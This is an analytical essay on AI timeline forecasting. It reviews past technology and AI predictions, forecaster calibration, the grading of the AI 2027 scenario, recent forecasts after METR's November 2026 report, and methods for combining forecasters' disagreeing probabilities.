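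A rapid transition doesn't require an explosion in the strict sense. Ord warned that even a temporary acceleration could pack five years of progress into one. If AI would have needed six more years at the old pace to outperform experts at nearly all cognitive work, doubling the pace, with no further acceleration, would get it there in three, by the end of 2029. If it would have needed fifteen, the doubled pace would take until the middle of 2034, and only further acceleration could get it there by the end of 2029.

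## How have earlier forecasts gone wrong?

Every estimate of when AI will outperform experts depends on a judgement about what AI still lacks and how hard that will be to develop. People have made similar judgements about new technologies for over a century, and about AI since the 1950s. Some dismissed a breakthrough shortly before it happened, and others predicted one that didn't arrive on time.

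### Breakthroughs that experts didn't expect

Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. The evidence for his forecast is Wilbur's own recollection in a 1908 speech in Paris.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". According to *The Times*, he was discussing experiments that bombard atoms with protons, which use more energy than they release. He was right about that method, but his general conclusion was wrong. Nobody discovered nuclear fission until December 1938, so the writers who sometimes say he was dismissing it are mistaken. The first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction came in December 1942, nine years after his remark.

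Enrico Fermi led the team that produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled years later that in 1939 Fermi had called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what that meant, had said ten per cent. The colleague replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. This conversation is the source of the common claim that Fermi was 90% sure a chain reaction was impossible. He is a weaker example than the other two, because giving something a 10% chance is far from ruling it out.

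Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used these cases in 2017 to argue that even insiders will get little warning of AGI. To someone who doesn't know how to build a technology, it seems about as difficult two years before it arrives as fifty years before. The arrival date also depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them. Physicists outside Fermi's project could have thought a reactor was decades away while one was already running under a sports stand in Chicago. Finally, people judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

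He also described a conference panel on which most of the leading AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50% and 60%, and within months a paper reported up to 70%. The Winograd prediction still seems to have held, because systems reached about 90% only in mid-2019, after the two years had run out. So a specialist who thought about a specific task could correctly rule it out for the next two years, though by a narrow margin.

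Yudkowsky called the problem the lack of a fire alarm. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported it, compared with a tenth of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. With a fire alarm, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that signs of approaching AGI would always be open to dispute, like the smoke.

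METR's November assessment of Anthropic fits his prediction. It persuaded Kokotajlo's group that an intelligence explosion is likely in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), however, quotes a sceptic who complained that the redacted report "is missing too much". But people would also dispute a sign that turned out to be false, so the dispute doesn't show whether AGI is close.

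### The breakthroughs that never came

Wright and Rutherford are famous examples because flight and nuclear power arrived. Few people keep track of the times experts were right to dismiss something. In 1989, for instance, two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Most physicists soon dismissed the claim, and cold fusion still doesn't work. Experts can also be far too hopeful. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades.

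Suppose ten of 1,000 possible technologies will arrive within three years, and experts dismiss six of those ten and 900 of the other 990. The experts have missed most of the breakthroughs, which gives later writers plenty of anecdotes. Yet only 0.7% of the technologies they dismissed (six of 906) arrive within three years, compared with 1% of all the technologies. In this example, an expert's dismissal is weak evidence that a technology is far off and doesn't suggest that it is near.

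Yudkowsky acknowledged that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. His examples therefore support only the claim that an expert's inability to see how to build AGI is little reason to rule it out. They don't establish a probability of AGI in the next three years.

Estimating how often technology advances suddenly requires a count that includes technologies whose progress was steady. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Its report, *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that clearly exceeded a century of progress, another five that equaled between ten and a hundred years, and 48 more that departed from a trend less clearly.

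Two of the largest jumps were in the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic. According to AI Impacts (2015), the first non-stop transatlantic flight, made in 1919 in a converted bomber at 106 knots, was equivalent to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots and was equivalent to about 500 years. Other trends were smooth. According to AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress*, particle accelerator performance never jumped by more than ten years of progress.

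If the 37 trends cover a century each on average, ten large jumps occurred in 3,700 years of observation, so any one trend has about a 0.8% chance of a large jump in three years. Counting all 63 events raises the chance to about 5%. Both figures are probably too high for a typical technology, because AI Impacts mostly examined cases that looked likely to contain a jump, as it acknowledges in *Discontinuous progress investigation*.

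The count also depends on what one measures and what trend one expects. The size of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped ahead of trend many times if the expected trend is linear or exponential, but never by more than ten years if it follows a particular hyperbolic curve. In a comment on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a reader complained that early atomic bombs look ordinary if one measures explosive power per dollar, although they were about a million times more energy-dense than chemical explosives.

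These figures can't be used as the probability of a rapid transition, because the transition doesn't require AI to depart from its trend. Some straight-line extensions of METR's time horizon already reach ten work-years in 2029. A smooth trend can also produce a sudden jump in something else. By 1919 the range of aeroplanes had grown enough for them to cross the ocean, and the transatlantic record jumped from the speed of a ship to that of a plane, though planes had not abruptly become faster. AI could likewise improve steadily until it can replace researchers, and the effects could then be abrupt.

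### Predictions that came too early

AI's founders were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved.

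These failures are good evidence against trusting a confident early date. They are weaker evidence that early dates are less accurate than late ones, because until AGI arrives, the only forecasts that can be checked are those whose dates have passed, and all of them are misses. Someone who said in 1965 that AGI would take 200 years may turn out to have been further off than Simon.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known recent mistake. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed and cites a 17.3% rise in the number of American radiologists between 2014 and 2023. That rise shows that AI had not displaced radiologists, but not whether it read scans better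 than they did, which is what Hinton predicted.

The Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026, four of them as misses. The misses were Hinton's forecast, Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce in 2025. This record doesn't show how reliable such people are in general, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and uses AI models to check its verdicts.

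The verdicts are also debatable. Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce. The site credits its one success, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to Yudkowsky, who had said only that the chance was at least 16%.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, thinks company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that someone who expected whatever leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. A delay of that kind matters little to a forecast for 2029 if the promise is for next year, but much more if the promise is for 2028, because tripling the wait would push it well past 2029.

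### Predictions that came too late

Recent forecasts of AI's performance on tests have mostly been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in the risks under discussion. Three of its AI questions concerned scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts), and a fourth concerned the Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes.

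| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the specialists'. But they are not independent. A single underestimate of how fast language models would improve could have produced all four errors, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

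The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture more than thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions resolved so far, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and the typical participant was no more accurate than a simple extension of the current trend.

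Todd found similar underestimates over the past 18 months, including his own. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

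The largest error was about original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated the proof yet. He had estimated a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

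Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated gains at low scores. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as comparable to going from 10% to 12%.

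Todd scored forecasts for a period of unusually fast progress, and he had few formal forecasts of his own to score. Three of his outcomes fell inside his intervals, and the other two fell outside because AI progressed faster than he expected. If those were 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or total economic output by now.

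Other surveys were more accurate. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Several years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their answers "just right" overall, though progress with language had come sooner than they expected and progress with robots and games had come later. Open Philanthropy examined a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that participants had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers.

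At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, half of whom expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They were slightly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and 20 percentage points too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The group, many of whom already expected fast progress, was nearly right about most of the benchmarks but badly underestimated revenue.

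### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it made many dated, numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 32 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 49 months, until mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 43 months, until late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved their estimate at the 65% pace to mid-2030.

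The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, and its valuation was about four months behind. The average also depends on the weighting. If every prediction counts equally, rather than every category of predictions, the mean pace in February was 75% and the median 84%.

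Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, which matters most for the predictions without numbers. They rated the scenario's claim that AI would work more like an employee in 2025 as "fairly accurate", but the Ledger counted a similar claim by Altman as a miss. By Ramez Naam's estimates of how well AI does real research tasks, the scenario was far too optimistic.

AI Futures Project has revised its timelines in both directions. When it introduced a new model in December 2025, it moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August the forecasters felt "somewhat more confident" because they had better methods and more evidence (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

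METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised Lifland and colleagues less than three months later. It implied a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI, which was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They reported that even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, an acceleration at least that large by November had less than a 4% chance. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

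One such surprise favours models that gave it a higher probability, though it doesn't discredit the others. Suppose someone had thought Kokotajlo's model and a broader one equally plausible, and the broader one gave the event a 12% chance. The event would raise the broader model's probability from 50% to 75%. The update should be smaller if METR's estimate might be wrong. At the bottom of METR's range for overall progress, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.7.

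Kokotajlo's forecast of the date has held up better than his model's forecast of the acceleration. His 80% interval in March was wide enough to include the dates he now thinks likely and the dates expected by many people who disagree with him.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Psychologists have studied overconfidence since the 1960s, often by asking people for an interval that should contain the answer to a factual question. In an early experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for intervals that they were 98% sure contained the true value. The students should have missed about 2% of the time, but they missed roughly 40% of the time. Feedback on their mistakes reduced their overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

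Scientists make the same error in their own fields. In 1941 the recommended value for the speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. The true value is about 16 higher. The physicists had allowed for the errors they knew about, but their instruments and methods also had errors they didn't know about.

Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, found that people gave very narrow intervals when forecasting AI. He asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For example, readers gave a range for the share of competitors that the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini (2025) pointed out in *AI forecasting retrospective* that no single value lies inside more than half of their ranges, so at most half of the readers can be right.

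Carlini could show this overconfidence before any outcome was known. A well-calibrated group might still be mostly wrong on one question, because the same event could surprise everyone. But he found the same overconfidence on every question. If at most half the ranges can be right on a typical question, the group can't be right 90% of the time over the whole set, however the future turns out. His readers included people who expected AGI to put everyone out of work and people who thought AI would never be useful, and he considered almost all of them overconfident. They were volunteers with nothing at stake, so professional forecasters may do better.

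If someone's 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, they should be about 2.4 times as wide, assuming a bell curve. The middle 90% of a bell curve extends 1.64 standard deviations on either side of the centre, while the middle 50% extends only 0.67.

The next table applies this and two smaller corrections to two confident forecasters. The sceptic has a median of 24 years and an 80% interval from 8 to 72 years. The optimist has a median of two years and an interval from 20 to 29 months. Both forecasts are lognormal, so "wider" means wider on a logarithmic scale. For example, widening the sceptic's interval 1.5 times gives a range of about 5 to 125 years.

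| Width of the corrected interval | Sceptic's chance of arrival within 3 years | Optimist's chance of arrival within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| 1.5 times as wide | 5% | 97% |
| 2 times as wide | 11% | 92% |
| 2.4 times as wide | 16% | 88% |

The medians stay the same, but after even the smallest correction, neither forecaster can treat the question as settled. The full correction is probably too large for people who have already thought hard about being wrong, such as Kokotajlo and Ord, whose intervals are already wide.

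### How far to correct a forecast

The underestimates since 2022 might also justify moving the median earlier. Suppose progress has been a quarter faster than a forecaster expected and will stay that way. The sceptic's median would fall from 24 years to about 19, and the chance within three years would rise from 0.8% to 1.5%. Widening the interval by half changes that chance much more. For a forecaster with a median of 12 years and a constant hazard rate, the same speed-up would raise the three-year chance from 16% to 19%.

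Only people who haven't yet taken the recent data into account should make this shift. Todd had stopped making his two mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate after that. Someone who moved to much earlier dates in November because of METR's report, and now corrects again because forecasters underestimate AI, may be counting the same evidence twice. Mowshowitz worried that some people had overreacted to the report and were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, though he also thought many should have changed their minds months earlier.

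The shift should also stay modest because most of the underestimates concerned benchmarks. A benchmark result helps to choose between two views of the future only if they predict different results. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 forecast faster benchmark progress than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with those who expected longer timelines doing slightly better. Epoch AI adds that people can agree about future scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. A major difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI.

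The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. The results therefore don't settle whose long-range views to trust either.

One of the tournament's remaining questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, is closer to the issue. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the odds will shift ninefold towards the specialists' forecast, but if he doesn't, they will shift only about 9% towards the superforecasters', because both groups expected that outcome.

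## What do forecasters expect now, and what does their disagreement justify?

Past accuracy doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, so anyone estimating the probability of a rapid transition in the next few years has to use forecasts that disagree. Some forecasters moved to much earlier dates in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. Others have not published a forecast since the report.

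### Forecasts before and after November

Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones. The first, a "superhuman AI researcher", exists once a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, "top-expert-dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no large, deliberate slowdown in AI development. Mowshowitz reports that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

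The group extrapolated three recent trends. Progress in AI's "research taste", roughly its judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The amount of its research that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and the productivity gains that staff report give mid-2028. In a separate estimate, the group kept only the runs of its own simulation that match METR's estimate for November. Those runs give a median of February 2027, or later if they must also match a smaller acceleration in May.

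Paul Christiano made a similar forecast in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He cited METR's report and how well AI now does at research in mathematics and computer science. Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. He had earlier given a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does.

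The table also includes forecasts that predate METR's report, such as one by the blogger Scott Alexander, from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, and one by Dario Amodei, from Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
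| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1/3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated |
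| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | None |
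| Amodei | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" in a data centre | 90% within ten years | None stated |
| Alexander | Before November 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Median 2047 | None |

### How much do they really disagree?

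The forecasts range from 2027 to 2050 partly because they use different milestones. The two Metaculus medians are four years apart, although both questions concern "general" AI. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could transform AI research years before it met that standard.

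Alexander's forecasts show how much one person's expectations can differ between two milestones. His figures imply about a one in three chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2029. He gives only a 25% chance that AI will then take less than three years to do even half of those jobs in practice. If the two estimates are independent, the 25% chance that such AI arrives by 2027 and the 25% chance that it then spreads that fast give about a 6% chance of both.

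The 35–65% range assumes no slowdown. Including the 30% chance of a slowdown assumed earlier would lower it to about 25–46%. The institute's medians assume that AGI arrives this century, but its panel gave about a 20% chance that it doesn't.

Some forecasts are closer than they look. Assuming a constant hazard rate, Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year implies about a 36% chance by the end of 2027. That is near the bottom of the range Lifland and colleagues give for top-expert-dominating AI. Superintelligence is presumably harder to reach, so their probability for it would be lower and may be close to Christiano's.

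But people also disagree when the milestone and the window are the same. In their debate about an intelligence explosion before 2029, Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Ege Erdil put it at about 20%, a difference of at least a factor of four in odds. Erdil is known for long timelines, yet his figure is twenty times the 1% threshold below which the event could be called ruled out. In 2023, both also answered the same question about when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but Ord points out in Forethought that their distributions overlapped a good deal.

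Ord suspects that some disputes are only about emphasis. People worried about AI say it could transform the world within a few years, and more cautious people say ten to twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's own probability distribution over timelines.

### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord argues that when smart, informed people keep disagreeing about a date, their disagreement is itself evidence, and nobody should hold a narrow distribution. Someone with a narrow distribution sees very little chance that the people who disagree with them are seeing things more clearly, but when two equally capable people disagree, each is right about half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

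His second reason is that the forecasters' own distributions are broad. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, every 80% interval spanned at least 50 years. AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers gave 80% intervals that ran from years to centuries, even though the researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023.

It matters that the disagreement is lasting, because some disagreements disappear once people exchange what they know. Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* describes a test of this by the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together experts who were worried about an AI catastrophe and superforecasters who weren't. The experts spent a median of 31 hours reading new material and debating with the other side, and the superforecasters spent 80. The experts' probability of a catastrophe before 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while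 the superforecasters' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. A catastrophe by 2100 is a different question from the date of AGI, but the result makes it less likely that such disagreements persist only because each side hasn't heard the other's arguments.

Forecasters on both sides have changed their minds in response to evidence, which makes it harder to dismiss either side as stubborn. Ord cites an essay in which Helen Toner observed that "long timelines" once meant no sign of AGI for at least 30 years and now often means 10 or 20 years. The average forecast on Metaculus shortened from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. If everyone keeps moving in the same direction, though, those who forecast early arrival may have been right, and the disagreement would then justify a narrower range of dates than Ord claims. The AI Futures Project's revisions are a counterexample. According to The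 Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the group's model put superintelligence in 2034 as recently as the end of December 2025.

Disagreement among forecasters justifies giving some probability to the dates that informed people consider likely, rather than spreading it evenly over every possible year. For a rapid AI transition, those dates include the next three years.

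### Combining two probabilities

Suppose two forecasters put the chance of a rapid transition by the end of 2029 at 20% and 1%, and someone trusts them equally. The simplest way to combine their views is to average them:

(20% + 1%) / 2 = 10.5%

Another method averages the odds instead, using a geometric mean. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% becomes 0.25 and 1% becomes about 0.0101. Then

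√(0.25 × 0.0101) ≈ 0.050

and converting these odds back gives 0.050 / 1.050, or about 4.8%. The geometric mean is lower because it works with ratios, and 1% is further from 10% in ratio terms than 20% is.

The arithmetic mean makes sense when one forecaster has the right model and we don't know which. This is the same calculation we used earlier for an argument that might be mistaken, with the second forecaster's view as the fallback. The geometric mean makes sense when forecasters share a model but make random errors in applying it, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

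The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the forecasts are combined. Suppose both forecasters accept evidence that is five times as likely if the transition is coming than if it is not. Their probabilities rise to about 56% and 5%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 20%, the same as updating the old combined figure of 4.8%. An ordinary average of the two updated forecasts gives 30%, but updating the old average gives 37%. Shifting weight towards the forecaster who had considered the evidence more likely removes this discrepancy.

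Averaging seems the better choice for AI timelines, because forecasters such as Erdil and Lifland disagree about which model is right, and a compromise between their models may not describe anyone's view of how AI works.

The choice matters more as the low forecast gets lower or the high forecast gets less weight.

| Weight on the 20% forecast | Other forecast 1%, average | Other forecast 1%, geometric mean of odds | Other forecast 0.1%, average | Other forecast 0.1%, geometric mean of odds |
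|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

With equal weights, every result stays above 1%. But the geometric mean can fall below 1% if a very confident sceptic's forecast is combined with one that has only a quarter of the weight. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other forecasts, which is a good reason not to use it with people who claim certainty.

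Many surveys report a median, which is a third way of combining forecasts and ignores how far the other forecasts are from the middle one. If five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 20% and 40%, the median is 1%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 2.4%, and the average is about 12%. So a panel's median can be 2050 even if a sizeable minority expect AGI within a few years.

### Shared evidence and self-selected experts

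Forecasters who rely on the same evidence should count for less than the same number of independent forecasters. Suppose ten people say 20% because they all read the same report, and one sceptic says 1%. Averaging all eleven forecasts gives about 18%, but treating the ten as a single view gives 10.5%.

Agreement can be strong evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose two people start at 4% and each finds different evidence that is six times as likely if the transition is coming. Each ends up at 20%, and together their evidence justifies 60%. If they both found the same evidence, it justifies only 20%. November's revisions are closer to the case of shared evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest single source, Christiano cites it too, and several of the group's methods use data from or about Anthropic. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than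 it would be if each had studied a different company. Sceptics also share arguments, so their agreement should be discounted in the same way.

Self-selection is a more serious problem. People who think AGI is near are more likely to spend their careers forecasting it than people who think it is far off. Suppose 100 of 1,000 informed people put the chance of a rapid transition at 20% and the other 900 put it at 0.5%. If half of the first group publish forecasts but only one in twenty of the second do, the published forecasts average about 11%, while the average among all 1,000 is about 2.5%. In this example, correcting for self-selection cuts the estimate by more than three quarters, but it stays above 1%.

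Superforecasters are a useful check because they earned the title by forecasting subjects other than AI. Their median of 2047 for AGI is only three years earlier than the experts' 2050. For a median 24 years away, the distributions considered earlier gave between about 0.8% and 8% for the next three years. Allowing for the panel's 20% chance of no AGI this century lowers this to between about 0.6% and 6%. We can't tell from the panel's median alone whether the probability of an early arrival is below the 1% line, and the median predates METR's report.

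### Incentives

AI companies may gain money, recruits and political attention when people believe that AGI is near. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is sceptical of this forecast, which it calls the only official AGI forecast by an AI company that its writer knows of. Anthropic has also spent more cautiously than its forecasts imply. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to the risk that a company whose revenue is growing tenfold a year could buy too much computing power too early and go bankrupt, even if it is right about the technology.

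Outside forecasters can have motives too. Lifland, his colleagues and Christiano all want to slow or pause frontier AI development, and an alarming forecast supports that case. But a false alarm would damage their credibility. Ord worries that if 2027 passes without incident, people will dismiss those who talked about it.

A reader can allow for company incentives by ignoring every forecast from an AI company. This removes Amodei's forecast from the table and leaves the rest, including Ord's estimate of roughly 10% for the first three years. The underlying evidence is harder to separate from the companies, because METR depended on Anthropic for its data.

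### Can a view deserve almost no weight?

Ord's argument applies to people who are about equally well placed to judge. Someone who dates AGI by astrology deserves little weight, and a sceptic might say that forecasters of an early transition are no better. The sceptic would then have no peers who expect an early transition, and so no reason to adjust their own forecast.

If a sceptic whose own estimate is 0.1% averages it with a forecast of 20%, the result stays below 1% only if the other forecast gets less than about 4.5% of the weight. With the geometric mean of odds, the limit is about 42%. A sceptic who uses the geometric mean can therefore take the other side fairly seriously and still rule out an early transition, which is a real weakness in the argument from disagreement. But a sceptic who starts at 1% ends up above 1% under either rule, however little weight the other forecast gets.

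Giving a group less than 4.5% weight requires a reason other than disagreement with its conclusion. Astrologers can be given less because astrology has no connection with AI. A consistent record of failed forecasts might also be a good enough reason, but in the recent tests of AI forecasting, people with short and long timelines were about equally accurate. A sceptic may be right that everyone who expects an early transition makes the same mistake, such as reading too much into benchmarks, but would need to be more than 95% sure of this to justify giving them so little weight.

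Alexander gives weight to people he disagrees with. His 25% for dates after 2045 includes some probability that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and some that AI will behave like a normal technology.

### Those who are sure of 2027

The same reasoning applies to anyone who is nearly certain that AI will outperform experts by the end of 2027. Suppose their own estimate is 99.9%, and they average it with 50%, the middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues. To stay at 99% or more, they can give the 50% forecast at most about 1.8% weight, or about 33% if they use the geometric mean of odds. Both limits are stricter than the sceptic's, even though the 50% forecast comes from the people best known for expecting AI to arrive soon.

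Nobody in the table who gives a probability is that confident. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI which dominates top experts arrives after 2027 at between 35% and 65%, even without a slowdown. Amodei's 90% within ten years leaves a 10% chance of a date after early 2036. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if a superhuman AI researcher were still some way off at the end of 2028, even if nobody had tried to slow AI development.

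## What is the best case that it will not happen soon?

Nobody in the table of forecasts gives an early transition a near-zero chance, but some people outside it do. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in autumn 2025, one writer put the chance of AGI arriving within seven years below 0.1%, and was more than 95% confident of that figure. Other sceptics accept that AI may become extremely capable, but expect people and institutions to take decades to make full use of it.

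### Do language models lack something essential?

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that a system trained mainly to predict text learns too little about how the world behaves to plan well. In September 2026 he still didn't regard language models as a viable path to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks cope badly with cases unlike their training data and also need explicit symbolic reasoning. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* goes further and argues that more data won't produce AGI without a breakthrough in philosophy first, just as Darwin did not derive evolution from measurements of beaks.

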